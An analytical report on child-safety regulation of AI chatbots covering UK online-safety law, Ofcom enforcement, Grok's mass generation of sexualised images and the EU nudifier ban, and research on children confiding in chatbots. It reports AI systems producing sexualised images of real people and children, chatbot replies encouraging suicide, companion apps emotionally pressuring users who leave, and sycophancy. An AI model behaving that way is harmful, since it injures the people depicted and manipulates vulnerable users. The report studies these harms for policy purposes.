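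The Online Safety Act may not easily cover even a chatbot reply that encourages suicide. The English offence requires an intention to encourage suicide, and the Act directs services to consider the state of mind of whoever controls an automated tool. A company could therefore say that it never intended its chatbot to produce such a reply. Ministers could write regulations that avoid this problem if they recognise it.

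On 18 March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the government preferred to extend Ofcom's regime. The bill became law on 29 April, and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the final text contains both such an offence and the ministerial power. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. A chatbot company outside Ofcom's regime in March therefore stays outside it until ministers make regulations.

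Parliament passed the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act on the same day. It gives ministers powers to restrict children's access to particular chatbot functions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Grants Fast-Track Powers to Restrict Children's AI Chatbot Access* (2026). These powers matter more for companionship because ministers can use them even if nothing illegal has happened.

On 15 June, the government announced how it would use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) says that "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or roleplay, will have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots will have to restrict similar features for under-18s. Under-16s will lose access to social media platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not to messaging services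 such as WhatsApp. They will also lose livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games.

The department cited more than 116,000 responses to a consultation, in which nine in ten parents supported the ban. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a government consultation, so actual support may be lower. Bereaved parents disagree about the ban. Esther Ghey, Brianna's mother, campaigned for one, while Ian Russell argued against it and wanted ministers to enforce and strengthen the existing Act. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK under-16 social media ban* that child-safety charities feared a blanket ban could backfire.

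| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography and content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | In force since July 2025 |
| Illegal-content duties for chatbots outside the Act | Ministers have the power but need to make regulations |
| Minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots | Announced in June, needs regulations |
| Social media ban for under-16s | First regulations promised by the end of 2026, to take effect in spring 2027 |
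| Midnight to 6am block for 16- and 17-year-olds | Proposed in July, and teenagers could switch it off |
| Device-level protections against nude images of children | Government promised a new bill in September |

The News International's *UK's midnight social media curfew for older teens explained* (2026) describes the proposed night-time block, which covers the same hours as the one Meta accepted in the United States. The device measures go further than anything in the American settlement. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, telling MPs that Apple and Google had offered useful changes, but that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised to legislate unless the companies solved the problem first, much as Lieberman had with game ratings.

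Neither the ban nor the romantic-companion rule would stop a 15-year-old from confiding in a general assistant. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship. If the ban works, children may move some of the time they now spend on Instagram to chatbots before ministers have decided what to require of most of them.

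Australia regulated companion chatbots sooner than Britain, and without a new statute. Its Online Safety Act of 2021 lets industry groups draft codes, which the eSafety Commissioner can register and enforce. In September 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes that require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual conversations and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, if necessary by checking ages. The codes took effect in March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 she also ordered four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. The codes cover conversations that are harmful but legal, which Britain has yet to settle how to handle. The codes' weakness is that the industry wrote the first draft, though Inman Grant could refuse to register a code she thought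 inadequate.

### Fines, feeds and VPNs

Ofcom's early fines were far below the maximum. In the last three months of 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and 4chan refused to pay. It also fined the owner of a "nudification" site £50,000 and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million, both over age checks. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened a much larger case, against Aylo, the company behind Pornhub.

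Ofcom has opened two investigations involving AI chatbots, both in January 2026. One concerns X and Grok, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing progress reports on it nine months later. The other concerns Novi, whose companion service Joi.com had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Ofcom is examining whether Novi used proper age checks to keep children from pornography. It could not have opened the same case against a companion chatbot that fostered emotional dependence but offered no pornography.

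The Act has not yet visibly reduced the number of children who see harmful content. Ofcom surveyed 11- to 17-year-olds in March and April 2025, before the duties to protect children began, and again that November and December. In both surveys, about seven in ten reported seeing harmful content, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’* (2026). The share who saw it in personalised feeds was 37 per cent before the duties began and 35 per cent after. The statutory report in October 2026, which covered the first nine months, also found no significant change, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

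These figures could hide an improvement. They count how many children saw such content at least once, so a child who used to see it every day and now sees it once a month would still count. The second survey also took place only four to five months after the duties began. Wright suggested to the Lords committee that new harms were multiplying, so a lack of change might not mean failure. That may be true, but nobody can test it without a similar group of children whom the Act does not protect.

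In March 2026, Ofcom told six large platforms, including TikTok, YouTube and Roblox, to strengthen their protections for children. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* reports that the platforms' answers about their feeds left Ofcom "deeply concerned", and that it promised to force change "by all means necessary".

The evidence on pornography is better because Ofcom tracked what children did instead of relying on what they remembered. With their agreement, it recorded activity on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8 per cent opened a pornography service, but 65 per cent of their visits lasted less than ten seconds, apparently because many children met an age check and left. Half of these visitors, or 4 per cent of all the children, reached at least one service with no age check and most likely saw pornography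 there.

Of the 257 pornography services the children visited, 118 checked ages, 18 had blocked British users and 121 were open to anyone. Ofcom had changed its methods since an earlier round, so it could not properly compare the two. But five children visited pornography services in both rounds, and four of them tried more sites in the second. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round. After the checks began, he visited 25 services and spent about twice as long on them, with nearly half of that time on one site without checks. Five children are too few to show what most children do, but his behaviour is what one would expect when some sites check ages and thousands of smaller ones might not.

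A virtual private network (VPN) can also defeat the checks by making a user appear to be abroad. Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 650,000 before July 2025 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Adults who did not want to show identification probably account for much of the increase. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had used a VPN in the previous six months, though people also use VPNs for privacy or to watch foreign television. On iPhones, turning on a VPN switched off the study's tracker, so the tracking data may miss the children who were best at avoiding the checks.

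Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that highly effective age checks work when companies implement them properly, but that no single method stops every child. It calls for app stores, operating systems and devices to add further layers of protection. It also says social media companies have failed to enforce their own minimum ages, and that guessing age from behaviour cannot support a ban because a child has to use the service for a while before the system can guess their age. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT also relies partly on behaviour. If ministers set the same standard for romantic chatbot features, OpenAI might need to check users' ages before offering those features.

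### Censorship and identity checks

More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act in the summer of 2025, but the government said it had no plans to do so. Many objections concerned speech. In the days after the July deadline, X and Reddit put some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine behind age checks. Ministers answered that the Act protects children without stopping adults from seeing legal content, and that it requires services to consider freedom of expression. Their answer describes the Act's text correctly but gives too little weight to companies' incentives. A company risks a fine of a tenth of its revenue for showing a child something harmful, but risks very little for hiding a lawful news photograph from a teenager or from an adult who refuses an age check.

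Privacy campaigners warned that age checks would create stores of sensitive documents. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users worldwide from a contractor whose work included handling appeals about age. Ofcom says companies must obey data-protection law and, in its 2026 report, urges them to vet their age-check suppliers regularly. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will need no new check when the under-16 ban begins, because they have had an account for more than 16 years or have linked a credit card to it. This is less intrusive than scanning everyone's passport, although it favours people who have already given a company their data.

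The ban has revived both arguments. A UK Parliament petition, *Do not ban social media for under 16s*, gathered 217,682 signatures, arguing that many young people rely on social media for friendship and support. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, has a more practical worry about extending the Act to chatbots. He thinks they would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considers too prescriptive already. Woods made almost the opposite complaint, finding that Ofcom did little where the Act was not prescriptive.

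Opponents have far less chance of defeating the Act in court than NetChoice had against California's Design Code. British judges can review Ofcom's decisions and ministers' regulations, and can declare that an Act conflicts with human rights, but they cannot strike it down. In August 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to regulations that could have placed the site under the Act's strictest duties. That month 4chan went to a federal court in Washington, arguing that Ofcom could not enforce British speech rules against an American company. A ruling for 4chan would leave the Act in force but make it harder for Ofcom to collect fines from companies with no staff or money in Britain.

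## Sexualised images made by Grok and the European Union's ban

Grok's sexualised images led British ministers to seek new powers over chatbots and the European Union to ban some AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been barred from offering in the EU any AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can easily make such material and lack adequate safeguards. The same law postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems by up to 16 months.

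### What Grok produced

In December 2025 xAI released a feature for editing photographs with Grok, its chatbot on X. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users could type a short instruction to alter pictures of real people, including by removing their clothes. Grok's account then posted the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

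The *New York Times* used AI models to sort a large share of these images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified a random sample. A third count comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Count | Images examined | Sexualised or scantily dressed | Apparent children |
|---|---|---|---|
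| *New York Times* | 525,000 | At least 41%, counting only women | No estimate |
| CCDH | 20,000 | About 65% | 101 sexualised images, or 0.5% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, sexualised or not |

From a sample, CCDH estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample contained only 101 sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone means the second figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture, either. CCDH also counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so many of the images were probably legal, but others clearly were not. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual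 image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, traced sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 to Grok's separate app.

Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account in early January admitted "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's reply is not a company statement. On 8 January X limited image generation on the platform to paying users, which reduced the number of images. About a week later it stopped Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing for all users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. But Conger and colleagues found that the account still produced pictures of women in leotards, and that Grok's app and website still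 made sexual images in private.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* lists investigations in France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil. On 26 January the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before releasing them in the EU.

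### The gap in the AI Act

The Commission had to use the platform law because the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, did not plainly forbid what Grok had done. Article 5 banned a short list of practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped from the internet, but did not mention sexual images. The duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and policing, but not image generators. The Act also requires companies to label deepfakes, but a label does little to help a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

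Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also had to assess "systemic risks", which arguably included abuse on this scale. But the Commission could not fine anyone under those rules until August 2026.

Criminal law covered much of the conduct. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make or share child sexual abuse material, including realistic fakes. A 2024 directive gives them until June 2027 to criminalise making and sharing sexual deepfakes of adults. Both mainly address the people who make or share an image, who are often anonymous, and neither sets safety requirements for the tool.

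### How the ban joined a bill about delay

Members of the European Parliament started the push for a ban, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). "Nudifier" apps had caused scandals for years, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude pictures of girls, but Grok drew the most public attention. The members added their ban to a pending bill, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Commission had proposed the bill on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the surge of images, to simplify the AI Act and postpone part of it.

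The postponement covers the duties for high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. For uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it moves to 2 August 2028. The delay also affects children, because the first group includes systems that decide school admissions or mark exams, and the second includes some safety components in toys.

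The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and member states that had been slow to set up national authorities. It justifies the ban separately, citing the spread of nudification tools and the harm they do to women and children.

There is little evidence that Parliament accepted the delay in return for the ban. When it adopted its negotiating position in March 2026, it was already asking for both. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that members proposed the same two dates as the final law, so they did not have to concede the dates to win the ban. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April, but the dispute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, was over how the Act should apply to products with their own safety laws. They reached a deal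 on 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The ban probably benefited more than the delay did from being in the same bill. Governments and companies needed the bill to pass before August because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun without standards. An amendment to such an urgent bill could become law within seven months of the scandal, which is quick for the EU. This roughly fits Kingdon's theory, except that the bill was ready before the problem arose.

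The ban made the package easier to defend in public. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the delay and the ban under one headline. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the omnibus as extending some timelines while "strengthening protections where possible". Some members who disliked the delay may have found it easier to vote for a bill that also banned nudifiers. But neither McNamara nor the law's preamble describes the ban as a trade for the delay. The White House, by contrast, openly offered a trade when it proposed child-safety laws in return for preempting state AI rules.

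### What the ban covers

The ban adds two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Police can still make such material for investigations where national law allows it, and companies can still test whether their safeguards work.

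A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the law if the system is intended for either purpose. It also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The law therefore covers general chatbots and image generators as well as apps that advertise undressing. Köver adds that someone who removes the safeguards from an openly published model becomes responsible for the altered version. This partly addresses a concern raised by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned against making open-source developers liable for every misuse.

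A business that uses an AI system breaks the law only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses it to undress a classmate in a photograph would be dealt with under criminal law instead.

The ban also leaves out many of the pictures that caused the outrage. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so most requests for a woman in a bikini would fall outside the ban, although CCDH counted such pictures. The definition of child sexual abuse material would also miss many pictures of children in swimwear. X could therefore comply with the ban and still let users humiliate people in much the way they did in January. Legislators had reasons for these limits, since a wider rule could have covered shops' virtual fitting rooms.

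The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000. Shutting down such a site or cutting it off from its customers would matter more than fining it.

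### Banning a tool and removing its output

Congress had chosen a different approach in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act also grew out of an incident involving children. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into fake nudes. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

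The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. The penalty is up to three years in prison if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Free-speech groups objected that 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint, so platforms may delete whatever anyone reports.

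Suppose a boy uploads a 15-year-old girl's photograph to a nudifier site and shares the result in a group chat. Under the American law, he has probably committed a crime, and she can demand that a platform remove the picture. But she first has to learn that it exists and find it, and by then her classmates have seen it. The law also does not require the site to stop making more. Under the EU's ban, the site should never have been able to make the picture, but if it does, the ban sets no deadline for removing it.

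*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that no EU law sets a deadline for removing manipulated sexual images, while America and Britain now both require removal within 48 hours. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found eight, all women, in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudifier beside their biography or portrait. Removal also has limits, since Google still returned results for ten members from a site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

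Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". She is right about the girl in the example, but a ban is not enough to protect the girl either if the site is abroad and ignores it. The two laws would work better together. Shultz and colleagues also want duties for the hosts, payment companies and app stores that nudifiers depend on.

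### The first days of enforcement

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban applies from 2 December. That morning, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard was a tick box where users confirmed that the person in the photograph had agreed. Under the new law, tools built for intimate images should collect consent in a way that can be demonstrated, and a box ticked by someone other than the person pictured hardly demonstrates that person's consent.

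The investigators tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph to avoid using a real person's picture. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This does not prove that the sites broke the law, because for images of adults the ban protects only real, identifiable people, but there was no sign that the sites could tell a real person's photograph from a generated one.

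The first day is too early to judge the ban's effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that one site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The Commission had also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. This may achieve more than pursuing each site, since Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

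The text of the ban should last. European judges can strike down EU laws that breach fundamental rights, but this one is limited to realistic sexual images and requires only reasonable safeguards from companies that did not set out to make them. Changing it would require a new law, and few politicians would want to propose one that legalised nudifiers. The high-risk duties had much weaker political protection. Legislators postponed them days before they were due to start, and could do so again.

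### A narrow ban or general duties

A narrow ban suits this harm unusually well. A fake nude picture of a child is itself the injury, so regulators do not have to settle the sort of dispute over causation that complicates the chatbot deaths. Companies already know how to refuse requests and filter images, though Köver notes that people can get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google. The ban can also take effect without the technical standards that delayed the high-risk duties. It requires providers to anticipate misuse, which is something like a small duty of care.

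Critics can reply that the EU banned these tools years after they appeared, and only once the most prominent chatbot on a major platform offered the same function. If legislators deal with each harm separately, the law won't cover the next one until another scandal leads to another amendment. General duties are supposed to make companies look for problems earlier.

The postponed duties would not have stopped Grok, however, because they do not apply to image generators. X already had a general duty under the Digital Services Act to assess serious risks, and the images appeared anyway. Such a duty, like a ban, needs a regulator willing to enforce it. In *Sexualized images on X*, AlgorithmWatch's Marsh argues that sexual deepfakes on X go well beyond Grok and that the Commission should do more about them. He also says X blocked his group's research into the problem.

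The delay matters most for the institutions responsible for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms, which includes Grok on X, but national authorities will have to deal with most of the small nudifier sites. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver, while Ireland's AI office was only five months old when the ban began. Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that the country had not yet named an authority. The EU postponed the general duties partly because national authorities were not ready, but it is relying on them to enforce the ban.

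## Whether the rules fit the harm

The harm from a conversation is much harder to identify than the harm from a fake nude picture. About a third of American children have talked to AI about their feelings, and very few of them come to serious harm. Researchers have not established whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Experiments on adults have shown some ways chatbots make people attached to them, and this evidence supports some of the new legal duties much better than others.

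### How many children confide in chatbots

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37 per cent, or about a third of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a similar share, a third, had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

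Other surveys give much higher figures. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. In 2025, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion. The totals depend heavily on the question. Before a chemistry test, a boy in OPB's article kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, which one survey might count as emotional support and another as homework.

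Serious harm is harder to count. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17 per cent of children who used chatbots said a chatbot had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of the children who said this had told a trusted adult.

The best figures on suicidal conversations come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not separate minors from adults, and it warned that better methods could change the estimate substantially. The figure also does not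 show whether ChatGPT made these people's distress better or worse, since some people who are already thinking about suicide will mention it to a chatbot they use every day.

### Why the deaths do not settle the cause

In 2021 nearly 2,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide, or about 9 in every 100,000. Roughly three-quarters of teenagers now use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide and the rate stayed the same, nearly 1,500 teenage chatbot users would still die by suicide each year, and some would leave behind long conversations about their distress. Lawyers could therefore find many more cases like *Raine* even if chatbots had caused none of the deaths. But chatbots could also be causing dozens of deaths a year that go unnoticed in national statistics, because the total varies by that much for other reasons.

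Even a very large trial might not show whether a chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Suppose a million teenagers used a chatbot for a year, another million did not, and the chatbot raised the risk by a fifth. Researchers would expect about 108 suicides in the first group and 90 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. No ethics committee would approve such a trial. Researchers therefore measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness and attachment, and can only guess how these relate to the rare deaths that prompted the laws.

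Case records are the best evidence of what a chatbot said, but they cannot show what a teenager would have done without it. Collecting more cases does not solve this. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, cites a database of deaths associated with chatbots between 2023 and 2026, but such a list has no comparison group and omits people a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend.

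Surveys do have comparison groups, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. Common Sense Media found that 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may turn to chatbots, chatbots may keep children from their friends, or both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier. The psychologist Anne Maheux told OPB that preliminary data on young people also suggest effects in both directions.

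Researchers can also pose as teenagers and record how a chatbot responds. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent ChatGPT questions a troubled 13-year-old might ask, and judged just over half of 1,200 replies harmful. The group chose questions likely to expose failures, so that share is weak evidence of how often real children get such replies. That November, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory found that leading chatbots handled a single explicit statement of distress fairly well but often missed warning signs that emerged over a long conversation. OpenAI had already admitted this weakness on the day the Raines sued.

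OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent, in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures, OpenAI estimated reliability at over 95 per cent. The company wrote both the rules and the tests. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even an honestly reported score depends on whose judgment the company adopts.

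### What the controlled trials found

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

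People who talked to the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points better understood. At first they also enjoyed the chatbot 11 points more, but that gap shrank to 4 points over the month. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependency, though it is based on people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis. The warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

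Smaller trials also suggest that companion chatbots do most users little lasting good or harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their social lives, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which first-term university students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student for two weeks became about 9 per cent less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot became about 2 per cent less lonely, the same as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

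Some evidence suggests a short-term benefit. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, mainly because users felt heard. The results are compatible if the relief is real but brief. In the British trial, the warm versions also improved people's mood more than the cold ones after each conversation, but the effect faded over the month.

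Ordinary use of AI assistants may isolate people slightly, and most chatbot laws would do nothing about it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person, and were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants (84 per cent) used AI mainly for productivity, and without it they asked other people for help. If the same is true of teenagers, a homework assistant could isolate them a little even if it doesn't imitate a friend.

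None of these trials tested children, and none was designed to measure suicide. Teenagers may be more susceptible to a chatbot's warmth than the average British adult, or they may tire of it faster.

### Flattery, memory and reminders

Rules on how a chatbot treats its users have the best experimental support. In a Stanford study cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement. A rule against discouraging users from leaving therefore addresses a practice that companies' products have used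 effectively.

Ambrose advises legislators not to make a scapegoat of sycophancy. The experiments suggest this advice is too dismissive, although no trial has linked flattery to self-harm. The greater problem is that laws tend to forbid only excessive flattery. In the British trial, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, while the warmest version put them off. The median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. A company could therefore remove the gushing replies that a judge would call excessive without making users much less attached to its chatbot.

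There is less evidence for limiting memory. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and others one that did not, and memory made almost no difference to attachment or well-being. Participants thought the warm versions remembered them better, even when those versions had no memory. Four weeks of short chats may be too little to show the effects of a year of shared history, but for now the case for turning memory off rests mainly on the lawsuits.

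Rules requiring chatbots to remind users that they are not human are among the most common and have the weakest support. These rules assume that users become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing that they were machines. Some confided in a chatbot because it was not a person and would not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, the app already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

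Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. An isolated teenager may feel lonelier on hearing that her only confidant is a machine, and they fear that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They infer this from earlier research, and nobody has tested it in a trial. An opinion article in Undark (2025) instead recommends frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, also without a trial to support it. A notice at the start of a conversation is probably harmless, and a ban on chatbots claiming to be human prevents plain deception. Repeating the notice every hour, whatever the user is talking about, is harder to justify.

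### Crisis referrals and false alarms

Crisis referrals have a sensible purpose, and some indirect evidence supports them. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers to American crisis lines felt less hopeless and less intent on dying by the end of the call, though the study had no comparison group. But companies have not published how many users contact a crisis line after a chatbot suggests it.

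A company also has to detect that a child is in danger, which is difficult because such cases are rare. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot in a week, and 0.15 per cent of them, the rate OpenAI estimated for all users, show signs of suicidal intent. If the company's detector catches 90 per cent of these teenagers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 13,500 correctly and 99,850 wrongly, or more than seven false alarms for each correct flag. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

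| Teenagers at risk | Share of others wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (0.15%) | 1% | 13,500 | 99,850 | 7.4 |
| 15,000 (0.15%) | 0.1% | 13,500 | 9,985 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 (0.01%), in imminent danger | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 111 |

Even the 1 per cent error rate is hard to achieve. If each teenager sends 100 messages a week and the detector checks them separately, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000 to stay within that rate. Suicidal intent may be more common among teenagers than among all users, which would improve the ratio. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

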